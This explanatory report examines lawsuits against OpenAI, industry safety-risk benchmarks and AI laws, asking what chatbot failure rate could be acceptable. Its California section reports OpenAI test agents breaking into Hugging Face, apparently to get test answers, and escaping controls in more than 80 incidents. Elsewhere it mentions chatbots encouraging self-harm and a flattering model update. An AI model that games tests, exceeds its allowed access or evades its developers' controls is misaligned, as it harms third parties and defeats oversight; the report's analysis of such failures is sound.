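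OpenAI describes the harm narrowly, as this man's plan. The plaintiff will want a broader description, such as violence by a user whom the chatbot had encouraged. If the judge follows the approach to duty in *Garcia*, the broader description may be enough for the case to proceed, though *Garcia* concerned harm to the user, not to strangers.

The Tumbler Ridge families, who filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026, have better evidence of what OpenAI knew about one user. According to Michigan Public (2026), one plaintiff alleges that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" before the shooting but failed to tell the authorities. ChatGPT's failure rate hardly matters to this claim, which concerns a decision people made about a particular account. The families also allege that the version of ChatGPT the attacker used was dangerously defective,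 and the failure rate could matter a great deal to that claim.

### State governments and misleading claims about safety

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

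These are mainly consumer protection claims. Unlike families who sue, a state can usually obtain penalties for a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular injury. The main question is then whether OpenAI's public statements matched what it knew. A company that promised a "safe" product while its own tests showed dangerous failures could lose even if those failures were very rare. A company that published its failure rates would be in a better position.

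The states rely heavily on evidence from inside OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to show that the company should have known of the dangers, and argue that it released one model after another without enough testing. The states also cite guardrails that are easy to get around, and say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

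OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It is true that no system can be perfect, and under *Walters* that would be a reasonable start to a defence against negligence. It is a weaker answer to a claim that OpenAI misled consumers, because the states can ask why it did not tell users how imperfect the system was.

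### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's suit is about AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The state says about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July 2026. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

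Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Any incidents before the July attack are good evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen it, because repeated failures give a company reason to expect more. Later incidents can't show that, though they may show that OpenAI misled the public.

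OpenAI could answer that 80 incidents are few compared with the number of tests it ran. If it had run ten million, for example, the rate would be eight per million. This defence would be weak if hundreds of agents could repeat the same escape at once. It also would not explain why the company disclosed only a third of the incidents.

California is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and for penalties of up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant at most $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But in a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations of a similar law by the number of people who heard the false claims. If a court did the same here and found that OpenAI had misled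 a million Californians, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion.

### What the social media cases add

Several of these lawsuits follow a strategy that plaintiffs developed against social media companies. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, websites are generally not liable for what other people post on them, so the plaintiffs blamed the platforms' design instead. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that juries should decide whether Meta, Snap and the owners of TikTok and YouTube had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025).

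In March 2026 the first of those juries, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Most people who use these platforms don't suffer as she did, so the verdict shows that a jury may blame a product's design for harm to a minority of its users. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and the companies still argue that something else caused the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before a later round of trials, the two sides disagreed about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

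In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with state attorneys general, worth $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A settlement sets no legal precedent, but one of this size gives states a strong reason to try the same approach against AI companies. Chatbot developers may also have fewer defences than social media companies, which can say that their users wrote the harmful posts. A chatbot's replies come from the developer's own model, and courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

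### Is any failure rate low enough?

No court has yet decided whether any failure rate is low enough. The judge in *Garcia* found a duty without needing a rate, and the court decided *Walters* based on OpenAI's efforts and the plaintiff's lack of evidence. A trial in one of the San Francisco cases could bring OpenAI's internal failure rates into open court for the first time, but the jury would probably not name an acceptable rate, because it would be deciding whether OpenAI was liable to one family, and jurors don't normally have to explain their reasons.

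A judge is more likely to have to set an acceptable failure rate if one of the states wins. The states want orders requiring OpenAI to make its products safer, and an order to install "adequate safeguards" would soon lead to an argument about what is adequate. OpenAI could not obey an order that ChatGPT must never encourage self-harm, because no test can show a failure rate of zero. The judge would have to specify precautions, such as testing long conversations before each release, or set a maximum failure rate and decide who measures it.

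## What failure rates are accepted for aircraft, medicines, cars and other dangerous products?

A judge who had to set a maximum failure rate for a chatbot could look at how other industries do it. In the 1960s, British officials set numerical limits on acceptable danger for Concorde's certification. But regulators measure danger in different units, and some avoid naming a number.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA allows a probability of about one in ten million per flight hour for hazardous failures, which would seriously injure or kill only a few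 people.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. British regulators estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each kind one accident per billion flight hours.

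Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If a system and its backup each fail once in 30,000 flight hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. The FAA expects manufacturers to check that such failures are independent. With very narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

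The FAA normally won't approve a design that misses the figure, although the guidance isn't binding and a manufacturer may prove safety in another way. Meeting the figure isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. In 2019 regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. One faulty sensor could make the aircraft's software push the nose down, and Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly correct this. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document how fast they expect pilots to respond.

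A chatbot developer could copy the aircraft engineers by assuming that the model will sometimes encourage suicide and adding a separate monitor. If the model failed in one of every 1,000 dangerous conversations and the monitor missed one bad reply in 1,000, a bad reply would reach the user in one dangerous conversation in a million. But this calculation also assumes that the two systems fail independently, and both may fail when a user describes a suicide plan indirectly.

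### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses two main benchmarks for reactor accidents. Its guide for reactor operators, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, gives them as one in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the core and one in 100,000 for a large, early release of radioactivity. A country with 100 reactors at the first benchmark would expect one damaged core per century.

NRC staff (1997) described these benchmarks as "subsidiary objectives" to the commission's health goals. Under those goals, set in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death. The NRC therefore started from the risks people already face, whereas the British started from the existing accident rate of airliners.

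A reactor that exceeds a benchmark doesn't have to shut down. The guide applies when an operator wants to change something at the plant:

- If the change would raise the yearly risk of core damage by less than one in a million, the NRC will consider it even without a calculation of the plant's total risk.
- If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must also show that the total is below one in 10,000.
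- The NRC will not normally consider a larger increase.

The NRC describes the lines between these categories as "intentionally blurry", partly because its risk models are approximate and incomplete. For example, they can't measure the effect of a badly run organisation. The commission's new licensing rules, Part 53, are more flexible and let applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. Applicants then use these to show that the design is safe enough, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). One reason for the flexibility is that "core damage" means little for a reactor with liquid fuel.

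### Britain's limits on individual risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides a person's yearly risk of death into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Anything in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

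These limits grew out of the debate over nuclear power. HSE published its first account of tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

In the middle band, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of chemical sites, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that companies near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. The British test is stricter than the Hand formula, which in the earlier example didn't require a developer that had retrained its model to check every conversation as well. The British test might require this, because checking would cost only 1.7 times the harm it avoided.

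The result depends heavily on which people the risk is averaged over. If the injuries in the earlier example were all deaths, the average user's yearly risk (one in 13 million) would be broadly acceptable. The risk to someone who stayed in the at-risk group all year (one in 19,000) would be in the middle band. In the version where failures clustered in the most vulnerable tenth of that group, each of those people would face a risk of about one in 640, which is unacceptable even for a worker in a dangerous trade.

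HSE also recognises that small individual risks can add up to an unacceptable total, and that society may object to a risk because it falls on vulnerable people. The average risk of dying in a gas accident in Britain was about one in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping simple checks.

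HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance that an industrial site has an accident killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this figure on the risk from chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk only just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of danger.

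*The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* distinguishes two kinds of mass-produced risk: a tiny risk to each of a huge number of people, as with pollution, and a small chance of widespread harm, as with a nuclear accident. A chatbot poses both, because its ordinary failures are like pollution and a flawed update is more like an industrial accident. The hypothetical update that added 65 injuries in four weeks would exceed HSE's 50-death limit if the injuries were fatal and such an update happened more than once in 5,000 years. A developer that replaces its model every few months would find it very hard to prove that such updates are that rare.

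### How large is a "significant" risk?

American courts have mostly avoided fixed limits. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, because benzene causes leukaemia. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a "significant" risk.

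Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to judge where between them a risk becomes significant.

The examples also use different units, since the first risk is for one drink and the second is for long exposure. If 330 million Americans each drank three glasses of that water a day, it would kill about one person every day. Similarly, a developer that quoted Stevens to defend a one-in-a-billion risk of death per message would be defending about 1,100 deaths a year if its system handled 3 billion messages a day.

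Other laws don't require regulators to find a significant risk before they act. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to set recommended levels of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in drinking water, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987). The agency had concluded that no amount was safe. These levels were goals, and the enforceable limits could be higher.

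Car recalls depend on a similarly open-ended test. *United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned wheels that had broken on pickup trucks, many of them carrying heavy camper bodies. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal use, including foreseeable misuse. The number only has to be more than trivial. Courts should consider the failure rate, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. If the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it.

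The court also held that the government didn't have to identify the engineering fault, because a record of failures could be enough. A similar rule for chatbots would remove the need to find a faulty line of code, but the recall law covers only motor vehicles and their equipment.

### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no maximum rate of side effects for drugs. It approves a drug if the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will use it. If new dangers appear after approval, it can require a stronger warning, restrict who may take the drug or withdraw the approval.

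One FDA decision about antidepressants is especially relevant to chatbots. In 2004 the agency reviewed 24 trials of the drugs in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. Because untreated depression is also dangerous, the FDA kept the drugs on the market, but it required its most prominent type of warning.

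The extra risk in those trials was one in 50. A much smaller risk ended the use of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. After its launch in 1998, about one or two extra infants per 10,000 developed a dangerous bowel blockage, and Wyeth withdrew it the following year. Rotavirus rarely killed American children, so even this small risk seemed too high. In poorer countries the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Two later rotavirus vaccines, with an estimated risk between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, are widely used.

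An accepted risk can also become unacceptable when something better is available. The United States used live polio vaccine for more than 30 years, although it caused about one case of polio per 2.4 million doses. By the 1990s, the only polio cases contracted in the country were the eight or nine a year caused by the vaccine. In 2000 the US switched to the killed-virus vaccine, which can't cause polio.

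### Cars that drive themselves

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard based on human drivers, without specifying an accident rate. The government must write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without self-driving vehicles. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the requirements.

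Showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than the US average takes a great deal of driving. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

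Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's test also requires that nobody dies over that distance. Waymo counts crashes that cause deaths and serious injuries together, whoever was at fault. It reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

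Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though the count is only three. That count is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine. Deaths alone would be much weaker evidence, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

Waymo did the analysis itself and compared its cars with the average driver rather than a careful one. It also excluded freeways from the human figures and adjusted them for the streets its cars use. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human figures also vary a lot by city. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 crashes with any reported injury per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

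Waymo can make this comparison because police record serious crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps similar records of how often friends, websites or counsellors give suicidal people dangerous advice.

### Vaccines and compensation

The United States accepts that vaccines will injure a few people and compensates them through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits like those over polio vaccine had driven some manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, funds the programme. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

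In return, manufacturers get protection from most lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue over the design of a covered vaccine. The programme has no maximum injury rate. Since 2006, it has compensated roughly one person per million doses, according to federal figures, and many of those cases were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was the cause.

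The programme pays $250,000 for a death. At that rate, the chatbot fund described earlier would pay about 1,030 people a total of about $258 million a year, or 21 cents per user. But a fixed tax would give developers little reason to reduce their failure rates, and protection from lawsuits would remove another reason to do so. Vaccine makers also need the FDA's approval before they can sell a vaccine.

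### What the limits would mean per conversation

The next table converts these standards into a rate per conversation. It assumes that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users who each have 200 ten-minute conversations a year, or 240 billion conversations in total. It also assumes that everyone faces the same risk, that every injury is fatal, and that one failure in 10,000 causes a death. In the two aircraft rows, the chatbot is assumed to have only one kind of dangerous failure, and each accident counts as one death. The last row counts 50 deaths from one flawed model as a single accident and leaves out all other deaths.

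| Standard | Limit | Conversations per death | Deaths a year | Highest failure rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, unacceptable for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 2 million | 120,000 | 1 in 200 |
| FAA, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million per hour | 60 million | 4,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per person per year | 200 million | 1,200 | 1 in 20,000 |
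| FAA, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per hour | 6 billion | 40 | 1 in 600,000 |
| HSE, accident killing 50 people | Once in 5,000 years | 24 trillion | 0.01 | 1 in 2.4 billion |

The strictest limit is 12 million times lower than the loosest, and both come from HSE. The earlier example, with 94 deaths a year, would meet the first three standards and fail the last two. If only one failure in a million caused a death, every rate in the last column could be 100 times higher.

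The number of failures a rate allows also depends on the unit. An hour of flying exposes every passenger to much the same danger, but an hour with a chatbot could be about a recipe or about suicide. A rate of one compensated injury per million vaccine doses would allow 240,000 injuries a year if a dose corresponds to one conversation, but 1,200 if it corresponds to one person's year of use. The total also grows if each kind of failure has its own allowance. OpenAI's deployment simulations tracked 20 kinds, and if each were allowed a one-in-a-billion rate, the 40 deaths in the table would become 800.

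A chatbot's benefits are harder to count than a medicine's. The FDA can compare a drug's benefits and risks in a trial of patients with the same illness. A chatbot helps hundreds of millions of people a little, with emails and homework, while its worst failures harm a small group who may be using it for something else.

If a chatbot's users double, a limit on individual risk allows it to cause twice as many deaths, while a fixed cap on total deaths requires it to halve its failure rate. Under the same cap, a rival with a hundredth of the users could be 100 times as dangerous per conversation. A company could even benefit from splitting one chatbot into several, each with its own cap.

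The Automated Vehicles Act requires each vehicle to be as safe as a careful driver and the roads to become safer overall. To apply the second requirement to a chatbot, a regulator would need to know how many deaths the chatbot prevents and how many it causes, and nobody has measured either.

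## Has anyone set an acceptable failure rate for AI?

Nobody has set an acceptable failure rate for ordinary conversations with AI. The AI laws and codes in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to follow a process, and several apply only to disasters with more than 50 victims. Developers measure some of their failure rates, but generally don't publish a rate at which they would decide not to release a model.

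### The EU lets developers define acceptable risk

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce each danger until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". They must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that predictable human behaviour could lead to. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. (These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.)

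A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's definition of these risks takes account of a model's reach, so it might cover a rare failure in a model with a billion users. But the risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that encouraging suicide doesn't qualify, because much weaker models do it too.

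The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The developer defines tiers for each systemic risk and explains which tiers are acceptable. It must base the tiers on what the model can do, and may also use what the model tends to do, which would include a failure rate. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

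The Code allows a developer to estimate risk without a number, using a score such as "moderate" or a probability of "unlikely" combined with a "high" impact. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same one-in-a-million failure and both comply.

Before release, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A developer could commit itself to a number here, for example by stating that the justification would fail if a measured rate doubled. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code does not prove that a company has obeyed the Act, so the Commission could reject a developer's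 idea of acceptable risk. A series of such decisions might eventually produce an official limit.

The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. An American plaintiff might cite it as evidence of what careful developers do. The Code would help more against a company that had never written down a limit than against one that had chosen a lenient limit.

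### American laws on disasters

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

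- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

Companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose those thresholds themselves.

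The law specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not how likely it must be, so companies can disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is material, even if it is foreseeable. By contrast, Britain's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people includes how often such an accident may happen.

The definition excludes almost all ordinary chatbot failures. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot caused 94 injuries a year in separate conversations, so no single incident had more than 50 victims. Even 10,000 such injuries would not count. A flawed update that injured 65 people in four weeks would come closer to meeting the definition, because a lawyer could argue that the update was one incident. But California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, so the lawyer would still have trouble showing that the list covers those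 injuries.

New York considered a stricter law. The bill legislators first passed would have stopped companies from releasing a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. This wording would have made the bill hard to apply to very rare failures, which can be foreseeable without being probable.

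Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill's obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature dropped the ban instead of defining an unreasonable risk, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register by then, through a portal that opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An Illinois law also starts in 2027.

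New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents include a loss of control that injures even one person. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

A developer also violates the act if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The state could check a company's promise that a safeguard would miss no more than one dangerous request in 10,000, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had broken a promise to keep risk "appropriately low".

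### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals with individual injuries. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but it probably covers general chatbots like ChatGPT.

A company may not operate such a chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. The law sets no success rate for the protocol. If a company's system missed 1% of suicidal users, a court would have to decide whether the company had still maintained a protocol "for preventing" harmful content.

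Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The family of someone who died would still have to prove causation, but could rely on a specific legal duty in addition to the general duty of reasonable care. Complying with the law doesn't protect a company from other claims, because the law's duties add to existing ones.

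From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This counts how often the safeguard worked. If one company reports 9,000 referrals and another reports 5,000, the second may have missed 4,000 suicidal users or may have had fewer of them.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the public better information. It would have required companies to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user and to submit to regular independent audits, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The count would have been only a rough measure of failure, since a chatbot can raise the subject responsibly by asking whether a user is safe. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

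### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by early November 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an agreement in late September on voluntary steps that largely lets companies police themselves.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law. Its test for a defective design is much like the *Restatement*'s. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but courts would still have to decide case by case which failures were acceptable.

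In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

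The word "imminent" could exclude some very large risks. If a model had a one-in-100 chance each year of causing an accident that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and the accident would be 50 times as likely as Britain's limit for industrial sites allows. The risk still might not count as imminent, because nobody could say that the accident was about to happen.

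*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Other critics said the draft lets technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts" (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

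This last criticism treats the 50-victim threshold as a permitted number of casualties. The threshold would limit when the government could block a model, and people injured in smaller accidents might still be able to sue. But the draft would also override some state AI laws, and the more of their protections it removed, the more the threshold would work like a permitted number of casualties.

| Rule | Harm covered | Who decides what is acceptable | Status in December 2026 |
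|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risks | Developer, subject to the Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 victims or $1 billion in one incident | Developer | In force |
| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm | Courts, if someone sues | In force; reports from July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Starts in January 2027 |
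| AI LEAD Act | Injuries from defective AI | Courts | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage | Federal government | Draft |

### What stops a developer from releasing a model?

The large developers' safety frameworks mostly concern disasters too. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached a "High" level of ability, for example in biology. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used levels of ability, which describe what a model could help someone do, not how often it fails.

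For ordinary failures, OpenAI's system cards report scores on hard test prompts and, more recently, failure rates from simulated deployment. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it used the hard prompts in launch decisions, and that the simulations had also informed some of those decisions. It did not give a score or rate that would block a release.

A predicted rise in failures doesn't always stop a release either. When OpenAI simulated its employees using GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, the model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. GPT-5.6's predicted rate of disallowed sexual content was 40% higher than its predecessor's. OpenAI released both models. This may have been reasonable, because a new model can be worse in some respects and safer overall. But outsiders can't tell how large an increase would have been too large.

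OpenAI also has a technical reason to avoid automatic limits. It acknowledges that occasional large errors make its simulations less trustworthy for release decisions, because a predicted jump in failures may come from the simulation rather than the model. One GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21. An automatic limit based on that forecast could have let through a model whose actual failure rate was many times the limit.

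OpenAI says it blocks releases on the basis of judgment. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could only measure them indirectly. A fixed limit on known failures would not have replaced the testers' judgment, because OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time.

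At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not clearly say how likely their systems were to cause a catastrophe, according to 張. They also would not promise to block a model automatically if it failed an independent safety test.

### Insurance

An insurer can't easily avoid the question, because it has to either price a risk or refuse to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a business's general liability policy, the policy won't cover injuries that arise from generative AI.

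Some insurers accept a stated failure rate. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has offered cover that pays out when an AI system performs worse than its developer guaranteed. This works well when a business can measure its losses, for example when a fraud detection system starts to miss more fraud. The guaranteed error rate is part of a commercial bargain, so it isn't evidence that the same rate would be acceptable for injuries to strangers.

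Injuries caused by a chatbot are much harder to price. In the earlier example, expected claims could range from about $9 million to $94 billion a year because the number of injuries per failure is so uncertain. Catastrophes are even harder to price. Hyperdimensional wrote in 2025 that there were no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and suggested that government-backed collective insurance, as in the nuclear industry, might eventually be needed.

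### The case for a numerical limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished limits on a model's abilities from limits on risk. A risk limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered risk limits more principled, because they directly concern the harm people want to avoid, but harder to apply reliably. They advised choosing a risk limit, using it to set ability limits, and relying mainly on the ability limits when deciding whether to release a model.

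Researchers have since tried to produce the missing estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates come partly from human experts and partly from language models playing the role of experts, so they are still far from measured rates.

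Ordinary failures are much easier to count than disasters because they happen every day. The present laws therefore seem backwards, since they require thresholds for disasters, whose probability nobody can measure, but not for ordinary failures, which a developer can count in its own traffic.

Suppose a regulator allowed five cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 3.7. If the regulator simulated 200,000 replies before release and rejected any model with more than ten failures, it would reject a model with GPT-5.4's rate about 13% of the time. A model with 6.5 failures per 100,000, 30% above the limit, would pass about a quarter of the time.

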